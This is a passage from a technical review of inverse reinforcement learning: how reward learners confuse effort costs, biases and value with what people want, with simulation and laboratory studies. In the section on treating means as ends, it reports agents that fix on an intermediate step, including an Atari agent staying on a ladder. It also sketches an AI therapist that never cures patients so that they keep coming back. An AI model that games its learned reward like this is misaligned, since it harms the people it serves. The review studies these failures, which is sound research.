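Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But someone could then explain behavior in some situations by habit and in the rest by a list of rewarded steps, and choose the split to give the halves any relative complexity.

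A more practical objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no record of behaviour can supply. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions and using data to settle the rest. In the café example, the assumption might be that she considers every café she has visited in the past month. If she was at B last week, this rules out the lazy planner, and her walk to A becomes evidence about effort.

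They illustrate another source of evidence with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and call because she trusts her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence suggests he will. The call is the same either way, but her reasoning shows which she wants, because it reveals whether she estimated her chances from her cards or from Bob's manner. In the café case, the equivalent evidence would be whether she thought of B. An observer still has to interpret that evidence correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a variable labelled "chance of winning" may not represent the chance of winning.

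The theorem applies to a learner with no assumptions about the planner, and nobody builds such a learner. It still matters in practice because more data of the same kind can't confirm the assumption used to tell laziness from a dislike of walking. A designer could start from the noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the data, an approach that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising. But Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner from data in 2019.

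### Small errors about the planner

A designer who chooses a planner will get it at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 if they are unrelated.

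Proofs about the usual model, which assumes noisy rationality, show that a learner is certain to stay within a given distance of the true reward if and only if the person always acts as a noisily rational chooser would with some reward within that distance. The learner with no term for walking has no such guarantee, because the reward that fits her choices is far from her own.

Even a tiny discrepancy in behaviour can reverse the learned reward. Suppose a person slightly prefers one plan to another and chooses it 50.2% of the time. If a quirk in her planning lowers that to 49.8%, the learner infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any planner model in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, even a tiny discrepancy leaves no guarantee that the error will stay below any limit less than 1, the maximum. They grant that very weak preferences alone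 would be little cause for concern. But excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel along the way, leaving the preference weak. Their proof does require the learner to consider every reward of some fixed size. The error measure also ignores how much is at stake, so reversing a choice between two nearly equal plans counts as the maximum error, although it may leave the person hardly worse off.

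Mistakes about discounting can cause larger errors. Suppose a chore takes 980 points of effort today and brings 1,000 points tomorrow. Someone who multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.98 is indifferent to doing it. A learner that is given the payoff but assumes a factor of 0.99 would explain her indifference by inferring an effort cost of 990, which is 10 points too high. If two coffees differ by 4 points, an error of that size can determine what a robot does. Larger effort costs and payoffs would make the error larger. Skalse and Abate prove that any mistake in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5 in every environment where actions have some effect.

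The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about where actions lead, at least when the reward may depend on where an action lands. For example, on a slippery grid, a step to the right might land straight ahead or on either diagonal with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each landing place has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

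An error about β, by contrast, doesn't affect the ranking of policies. All of these results describe the worst case, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. They don't show how often a learner would encounter such a pair. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set of candidate rewards might avoid some of the trouble. For example, a designer who knew that no errand takes more than 20 points off this person's reward could exclude the candidate with the 980-point chore. But the restriction might also exclude the true reward.

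Even with the correct planner, the reward can remain too ambiguous if the person's preferences change over time. The standard model discounts exponentially, by a fixed factor γ at each step, but many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1, in which a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home, and she would not have joined if she had foreseen this.

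The effort of exercising stays the same, but its weight doubles as it comes closer. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of behaviour does not determine what the person would do if she discounted exponentially. For any reward, another reward produces the same choices but has different best policies under exponential discounting. This holds in nearly every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, unless the two kinds of discounting agree on the first step. Even with unlimited data and the correct discount formula, a robot designed to act on her more patient preferences would need another source of information about them.

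### Several imperfect demonstrators

Several demonstrators together can reveal more than any one of them if the designer can say how imperfect each is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) declare an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, instead of modelling the planner. A reward function is feasible if, under that reward, no demonstrator exceeds their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible reward functions but never enlarge it.

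In the café case, if the reward has no penalty for walking and rates B's coffee 4 points above A's, a person who goes to A loses 4 points every morning. A limit of 2 points excludes this reward, so the learner must conclude that walking has a penalty for her or that B's coffee is not that much better. A limit of 4 points allows it. By choosing the limit, the designer decides whether laziness remains a possible explanation, so the limit is a normative assumption.

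Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best behaviour optimal. This happens if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. It can also happen when every demonstrator is poor, as long as some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude each badly wrong reward. Both results require that the declared limits do not exclude the rewards the learner is looking for.

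They tested the second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that jump to other squares. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and walked as if the rest did not exist, like a person who never thinks of B. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method based on noisy rationality improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' detours as evidence of what they wanted.

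In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on demonstrations from demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

A reward that gives every action the same score is always feasible, so Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor baseline. If nobody knows the limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance. That may produce a useful robot, but it doesn't show how much of a person's behaviour was a mistake.

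### How people judge a short clip

In all of these cases, a learner may misread the cost of a path or a failure of planning. It can also make the opposite error of treating an intermediate step as something the person values in itself. This can easily happen when people compare short clips, because a clip usually ends before the outcome.

Suppose someone is standing two blocks along the road to B, with six blocks still to go. One clip shows him walking two more blocks towards B. The other shows him turning back and walking two blocks home. From where he stands, the best plan is to carry on to B, which is worth 9 − 6 = 3. Researchers have proposed three scores for the clips:

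- *Partial return* adds up the rewards inside the clip: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ). Christiano and colleagues used this model.
- *Regret* is the amount the clip loses compared with the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, it equals V\*(s₀) − [Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(s_T)], where V\* is the value of continuing optimally, s₀ is the state at the start of the clip and s_T is the state at the end.
- *Bootstrapped return* adds what the viewer expects to happen next: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T). Here V is the viewer's own estimate, which may be wrong.

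| | Walks on towards B | Turns back home |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the best plan afterwards | 5 | 3 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |
| Bootstrapped return (with a correct estimate) | 3 | 1 |

With β = 1, a viewer who judges by partial return picks each clip half the time. A viewer who judges by regret or by bootstrapped return picks the walk towards B 88% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return can fit the 88% only by making the two blocks towards B worth 2 points more than the two blocks home, which mistakes progress towards B for enjoyment of the walk itself.

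Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examine how much harm it does to assume that people judge by partial return when they judge by regret. They cite their own earlier finding that regret predicts people's choices better. When people do judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return estimates the *optimal advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which measures how far each action falls short of the best one, so the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. If the learner estimates this function exactly, the best behaviour stays the same, because the function is the true reward plus potential shaping. But it ties each score to a state and an action on the old streets, so it has the same problem with a new footbridge as the log π reward.

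Estimation errors make things worse. If they push the best action's score in some state slightly above 0, a robot may be able to go round in a loop and collect that surplus each time. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on the reward available from the highest-scoring loop. They recommend skipping the reward and taking the action with the highest estimated advantage.

The regret model also requires the viewer to understand the environment. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a viewer wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. She prefers a clip in which it goes left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. A learner that assumes regret and correctly models the left side as a dead end infers that she values something there. If the learner instead assumes bootstrapped return, it can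 represent her false belief in the value estimate V rather than in the reward r.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if the viewer has a stable reward function and judges each clip by imagining that events continue in one fixed way. In the long run, the imagined future must also not depend on where the clip ended. They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed it could walk through walls. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. The learner used the same choice rule as the simulated people, so the test shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but doesn't show that people judge this way.

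Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V(s_T) then cancels. This design is well suited to measuring path costs. If two clips both end at B's door, one after six steep blocks and the other after eight flat ones, the viewer's hopes for the coffee affect both equally, so any preference between the clips must come from the walk.

### When a step on the way becomes the goal

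Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a robot can behave if its reward mixes in even a little value. They say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − w)·r + w·V\*

for some weight w above 0 and at most 1. Here r is the true reward, and V\* is the extra reward the person can expect from a state onwards, compared with the long-run average.

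The example has three states. In the ordinary state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of M. After the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. The intermediate state is a pure path cost because it is useful only for reaching the goal.

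When M = 100 and ε = 1/100, the best policy always tries to move on. It spends about 98% of its time in the ordinary state and about 1% in each of the others, and earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves to the intermediate state and stays there, and earns an average of −1 per step.

If the value of the ordinary state is set to 0, the intermediate state has a value of 97.06 and the goal has a value of 99.03. The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the goal because the long wait is over and the 100 points are one step away. As the weight on value rises, an agent that maximises the learned reward suddenly changes its behaviour:

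| Weight w on value | Learned reward per step for staying in the intermediate state | Learned average for always moving on | What the agent does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Moves on | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stays | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | Stays | −1 |

The mistake has no effect on behaviour until its weight passes a threshold of just over 2%, after which the agent stays for ever on a step that the person disliked and wanted it to get through quickly. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum weight, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough. The thresholds in their proof are stricter than this example needs. For a weight of 3%, they require M to exceed 10,000, although 100 is enough here.

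Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it doesn't cause this problem because the rewards it adds cancel out along the agent's path. A conflated reward is given again at every step the agent stays where it is.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an ordinary learning method can produce complete conflation, with w = 1. They assume that the viewer judges by bootstrapped return with a correct V\*, while the learner assumes partial return. The viewer compares pairs of single steps that start from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states together. The argument runs as follows:

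1. Both steps begin in the same state s₀, so r(s₀) cancels. The log odds of the viewer's choice are V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₁′), where s₁ and s₁′ are the two states the steps lead to.
2. The learner adds up the rewards of the states in each clip. The starting state cancels here too, so the learner expects log odds of r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′).
3. With unlimited data, the learner fits the choices perfectly by making these differences equal. Following the links from state to state, r̂ must equal V\* plus a constant.

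In the example, the learned rewards are therefore 0, 97.06 and 99.03, and the agent stays in the intermediate state. With a gap of 97 points and β = 1, the viewer would practically never choose the worse step, so a learner could not estimate the size of the gap from a finite set of comparisons. But the failure also occurs with much smaller prizes. When ε = 1/100, any M above about 1.01 is enough. With M = 2, the viewer picks the better step about 73% of the time in each kind of comparison, which a learner could easily measure.

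Adopting the bootstrapped model would not fix this on its own, because the true reward has cancelled out of every comparison. The learner would recover V\* but not r, unless it could work backwards from the transition probabilities. It needs clips that start in different places or last longer. Marklund and colleagues expect that with longer clips, a learner that still assumes partial return will recover a mixture of reward and value, which their own example shows can be just as harmful.

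### How far the result reaches

The theorems about getting stuck cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the danger extends to other environments where the agent can't return often to high-reward states and can linger in states with high value but below-average reward. They also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be the exact mixture of r and V\* that their definition requires.

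Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from outside the example comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward assigned value to that position in itself. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A therapist that had learned to value the one-minute successes could keep producing them and never cure the patient, because a cured patient would no longer come to therapy.

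A delivery robot would be at risk under similar conditions. If people had rated clips of its journeys, standing at B's door might score almost as well as handing over the coffee. The robot would gain by waiting there if it earned that score every minute and delivery ended its errand. If it could earn the score only once per trip, it would have no reason to wait.

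## Simulated demonstrators whose true reward is known

The proofs describe what a learner could infer from unlimited data. To measure how inaccurate a working learner is, a researcher has to compare the learned reward with the true one. This is impossible with real people because, as Steinhardt and Evans note, nobody observes a person's reward function directly. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward function, gives it to a program that plans in some flawed way, and shows the learner only the program's actions. The experimenter can then compare the reward the learner infers with the one the program was given.

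A common way to score a learned reward is to have a robot plan as well as it can with that reward, then add up what the plan earns under the true one. The café learner with no term for walking predicts the person's choices perfectly, but a delivery robot that plans with its learned reward earns only 59% of the maximum (4.8 points out of 8.2). An experimenter who had only records of real choices would see the perfect predictions but not this shortfall.

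### A task left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which completes the task but loses her 1 point, or waits, which loses her nothing. If she finishes by day nine, she gets a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth. The learner knows that working loses her 1 point and has to estimate R, which represents how much she cares about finishing the task.

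A perfect planner would either work on day one or never work, so each day Alice waits suggests that R is less than 1. Steinhardt and Evans compare two learners. The first assumes that Alice plans perfectly apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength.

After six days of waiting, the first learner assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring enough about the paper to write it. When she writes it on day nine, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it was before day one. This learner can explain eight days of waiting and then a day of work only as noise, and noisy choices reveal little about R. In the extreme case, someone who decided by tossing a coin each morning would produce this sequence with probability 1/512, whatever the paper was worth to her. The second learner never assigns a high probability to Alice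 not caring.

Someone who cares about a paper can still keep putting it off. Suppose the paper is worth 2.5 to her, the effort of working is worth −1, the reward arrives the day after she works, and she gives anything t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25. Working tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits, and the next morning she faces the same comparison. On day nine she can't wait any longer, so she works, because 0.25 is better than the 0 she would get from not working.

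The first learner knew the exact effort cost and still misjudged the goal, so measuring path costs separately does not help much if the learner is wrong about the planner. But Steinhardt and Evans specified Alice's nine choices directly instead of generating them from a chosen value of R, so their simulation compares the two learners with each other, not with a true value of R. Delay also does not have to be a bias. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, find that either kind of decision can explain it.

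### Self-control as an effort cost

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) simulates a dieter whose rewards are known. The dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie, and has two reward functions. A fast, automatic system scores the doughnut 1 and the kale 0, while a slow, deliberate system scores them −1 and 1. The deliberate system makes the choice, but overriding the automatic one takes mental effort. The effort cost is ψ times the reward that the automatic system forgoes.

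Kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so the dieter eats kale only if ψ is at most 2. The automatic system discounts the future more steeply, with a discount factor of 0.6 per step against 0.99, which makes it easier to overrule in advance. The dieter chooses kale one step ahead if ψ is at most 3.3, and two steps ahead if ψ is at most about 5.4. Peysakhovich set ψ to 5, so the dieter takes a doughnut within reach but chooses kale when ordering two steps ahead. On a grid with both snacks, the dieter walks to the kale by a longer route that avoids the doughnut.

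Peysakhovich then generated 50 noisy walks from every starting square and gave the learners the true discount factors. The learner that assumed a single rational planner inferred that the dieter likes doughnuts, mistaking the effort of self-control for a taste for them. Dieters who started near the doughnut ate it, and this learner could explain that only by a positive reward. An assistant relying on this inference would offer a doughnut rather than nothing, which makes the dieter worse off by the deliberate system's score.

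Learners with the correct two-system model inferred that only the automatic system values the doughnut. But a two-system model could still fail if its details were wrong. Peysakhovich simulated two types of dieter, which differed in whether the automatic system anticipated that the deliberate system would overrule it later. A learner that assumed this foresight ranked the snacks correctly for both types. A learner that assumed no foresight was right about the dieters without it, but made the same mistake as the rational learner about the dieters with it.

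The score also depends on Peysakhovich's normative assumption that the deliberate system's reward is the person's true utility. Someone who thinks enjoying a doughnut has some value could say the rational learner was partly right.

### Attention as an effort cost

Drivers can't attend to everything on the road. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate a driver who chooses a set of objects C to keep in mind before setting off. The driver then plans perfectly as if nothing else were on the road. The value of choosing C is

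V(π_C) − |C|

Here V(π_C) is the reward the resulting plan earns on the full road, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, so each object subtracts one point for mental effort. Someone overtaking on a motorway should attend to the car ahead and the car in the passing lane. Attending to a third car, parked at the roadside, would subtract another point without improving the plan.

Banerjee and colleagues represent habits by adding a bias λ for each type of object. For example, someone used to driving in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it. The driver is more likely to choose sets with a higher combined value and bias, following the same exponential rule as a noisily rational planner.

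The model was tested in a small grid world. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points, reaching the goal adds 100, hitting a traffic cone subtracts 10, and hitting a parked car subtracts 100 and ends the drive. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car that drives onto it has a 40% chance of slipping sideways.

Suppose an icy patch has a cone on each side. A driver who goes over the ice loses about 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. Attending to the ice takes away only 1 point, so an unbiased driver attends to it. A driver with a bias of −10 attends to the ice only if the benefit exceeds 11 points, so this driver goes straight over it. If there are parked cars on both sides instead, a driver who slips loses 100 points and also misses the 100 for reaching the goal, for an average loss of about 80. The driver with a bias of −10 now goes round the ice, but one with a bias of −100 still drives over it. In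 the paper's example, the driver with the moderate bias crosses the first of two patches, and the driver with the strong bias crosses both.

An observer unaware of these drivers' attention biases might conclude that they like ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard IRL could at least describe the behaviour that way. They generated 100 drives by a driver with attention biases of −10 for ice and +10 for cones. They gave the learner the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the cars, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust the amount of noise, the share of purely random actions and the discount factor.

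The original driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, but even the best-fitting driver used the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus can make an attentive driver cross ice, but that driver still plans around the danger of slipping, which the inattentive driver doesn't consider.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario in which IRL would fail, so their test shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. The result also depends on limiting the learner to a few bonuses, since a reward with a separate number for every action in every state, like the log π reward, would match the action frequencies exactly. A designer could at least tell from the bad fit that the model was missing something, which would not be possible with the café learner's perfect fit.

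### How well the biases can be recovered

Banerjee and colleagues next tried to recover the biases themselves. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each across 25 road layouts. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true values, but those for parked cars were less accurate. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving. Estimates of a driver's bias may therefore be least accurate for the most dangerous objects.

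They repeated the exercise in a realistic driving simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The driver under study was a trained program that could see only one other vehicle at a time. Its three biases concerned where that vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was on a collision course. With 80 drives of nine seconds each, or 12 minutes in all, the method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers.

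These results show that the method can scale to complicated roads, but the driving data were synthetic and the learner was given the reward, so it never had to infer whether a driver crossed the ice through inattention or to avoid a detour. Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of rewards and attention to future work, along with drivers whose attention shifts during a drive.

### Learning the planner from data

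A designer who doesn't know how a person's planning is biased might hope to learn the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this by training a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. After training, the learner can infer the reward by adjusting it until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did.

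The decomposition theorem shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. They then tried two further assumptions, one at a time. The first was that the demonstrator's reward is known on some maps, so the learner was given the reward on 7,000 maps and inferred it on another 1,000. The second was that the demonstrator is close to perfect, so the learner was given no rewards but started with a network that imitated a perfect planner.

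The maps were 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner earned, on average, when it used the inferred rewards.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average score |
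|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator's behaviour, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Network and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 71.9% |

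The 2.6% result illustrates the theorem in practice. Without a starting assumption, the learner found planner-reward pairs that explained the behaviour but were almost useless for acting on the demonstrator's behalf.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that the gain is much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. This is right for good planners but too pessimistic for the whole group of demonstrators. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned network 86.9%, but across all the demonstrators the network scored 89.5% and the exact calculation 71.9%.

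A larger limitation is that the experiment can't test whether a learner separates effort from preference. The demonstrators' true rewards included no effort cost for walking, and the learner could assign rewards only to squares, not to moves. As Shah and colleagues note, a learner can score well on these maps by finding only the best square, because a robot can then go there and stay.

### Fitting the level of rationality

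In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) kept the noisily rational planner and learned only its rationality level, β, which many earlier studies had set to 1. They first asked the demonstrator to pursue a few known rewards, chose the β that best explained those demonstrations, and then used it to infer an unknown reward.

When the simulated demonstrator was noisily rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. It was much better than the default when the demonstrator made many mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. In the café case, the person goes to B on 12% of mornings, although the trip is worth 2 points less to her. With the correct reward, β = 5 predicts such a trip about once in 22,000 mornings, so a learner that assumes this β will all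 but reject the correct reward after a single trip. A learner that assumes too low a β draws weaker conclusions but is less likely to rule out the correct reward.

They then gave the demonstrators systematic biases. Fitting β helped when demonstrators were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense part of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. When demonstrators were extremely short-sighted, the noisily rational model fitted their behaviour well, but too many rewards fitted equally well for the learner to identify the right one. For example, someone who barely considers the coffee at the end of a walk reveals very little about how much she likes it.

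A better β would not correct the café learner that has no term for walking, because changing β alters the size of its mistake but not the direction.

### Inferring the reward and the budget together

Shah and colleagues suggested a compromise between learning the whole planner and assuming one particular bias. Much of the later work does this by specifying how a limited planner works and learning only how limited it is. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as searching for a partial plan, acting on it and then searching again. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework in which the designer fixes some parts of the planner and learns others. In its example, the planner maximises reward minus separate costs for complex decisions and for processing observations.

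In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model a person as planning step by step and stopping early. The learner infers the number of steps, called the budget, together with the person's goal. Unlike a random-noise model, this model predicts that someone who plans only a few blocks ahead will miss café B every morning, not just some mornings. The approach matched or outperformed noisily rational models on navigation routes, people's utterances and human chess games, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

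Reward and planning quality can't always be estimated separately. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting β, the planning quality, vary from place to place. The probability of a path then depends on the sum of β(s)·r(s) over the places on it, so behaviour reveals only the product. A walker who tends to avoid a staircase may dislike it slightly and choose carefully there, or dislike it strongly and choose carelessly. Lerner notes that data from one person can't distinguish these cases, and proposes comparing several people who share a reward. He had not yet run the main experiments.

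In the economic theory of rational inattention, people acquire information only when it is worth the cost. Rawat and Rust describe a form of IRL that looks for a reward under which a person's choices are optimal once this cost is included. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers methods for estimating both a person's utility and the cost of gathering information. Because the problem is ill-posed, these methods produce a range of compatible utilities and costs.

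Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent attempt to infer a reward and a planning limit together, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their method learns one reward shared by several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the rewards after that. It then learns which planners best match a person in each situation. They applied it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway.

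On new episodes, the method that allows for limited foresight correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. But the two methods learned similar rewards. Their correlations were about 0.75 and 0.86, slightly below or about the same as those between repeated runs of a single method. In these tests, allowing for limited foresight mainly improved the account of how people plan and had much less effect on the estimate of what they want.

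Kim and colleagues didn't know what their participants truly valued, so they couldn't test which reward was closer to it. The better predictions don't settle this, because a program that copied people's actions without learning any reward predicted 69% and 79% correctly. They also simulated people with known patterns of foresight and recovered the ranking of how much each person's foresight changed near a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.90. Because that test held the planners fixed, it shows that the method can recover differences in foresight when the rest of the model is right, but not that it can also recover the reward.

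Other recent work focuses on the planner. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) fixes the task's goal and infers each person's effort parameters. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the environments that should reveal the most about a person's planning limits. Moving café B to find the switch point applies the same idea to path costs.

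### Weaknesses that the experimenter chose

A failure in simulation is strong evidence against relying on a method, because the method failed with clean data and often with help that no real application would provide. Peysakhovich's rational learner recommended the doughnut even with plenty of data and the true discount factors. A success is weaker evidence. Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about ice, cones and cars with a method that looked for those specific biases. If a real driver crossed the ice because she was late, the same method would have to attribute her haste to inattention.

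The experimenter also chooses how large the costs are. In the ice world, attending to an object costs one point, the same as driving forward, and this determines how often the driver overlooks something. The simulation is not evidence that people find these two actions equally costly, or that a fourth object is no harder to keep in mind than the first.

Ghosal and colleagues came closer to testing real people against a known reward. They told seven volunteers which rewards to pursue on a grid, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made the controls slippery for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people found easy. As Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, this design assumes that an experimenter can get people to adopt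 a reward function. A volunteer told to collect points may also want to finish quickly and press fewer keys, and the assigned reward does not include those costs.

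## Laboratory measurements of what effort costs people

Ghosal and colleagues could tell their volunteers which rewards to pursue, but not how much to dislike pressing the keys. Psychologists who study effort measure that dislike directly. They keep the outcome the same, vary the effort needed to reach it, and record which option people choose or how much money makes them switch. This is like moving café B until the person changes her mind, except that the switch point is measured in dollars instead of blocks.

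### Choosing the easier deck

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a law of less work, under which an animal or person gradually comes to choose the less laborious of two actions that bring the same reward. Nearly all the evidence for it concerned physical effort. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) introduced the demand selection task to test whether the law also holds for mental effort.

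In the first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured digit. If it was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck and only 10% in the other, so the second deck made people switch rules on almost every card. Nobody told them about this difference.

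People chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. The experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they weren't trying to leave early. The twelve people who denied noticing any difference between the decks still chose the easier one 71% of the time.

People may also choose the easier deck partly to avoid mistakes, but that does not explain all of the preference. In Kool and colleagues' experiment, error rates were 1.7% on the easier deck and 2.6% on the harder one, but the 14 people who made errors more often on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. In a second experiment with a different task, people were about as likely to repeat a choice after a block with an error (72%) as after one without (73%). In a third task, mental subtraction, people chose problems without carrying 73% of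 the time, and 62% of the time even before their first error in a run.

A few people in the early experiments seemed to prefer the harder option. Kool and colleagues suspected that these people liked a particular colour or side of the screen, so they changed the appearance and position of the options eight times during a session. Nobody then showed a strong preference for the harder option. If the harder option always came in the same colour, a reward learner could wrongly infer that someone who chose it for its colour preferred the extra effort.

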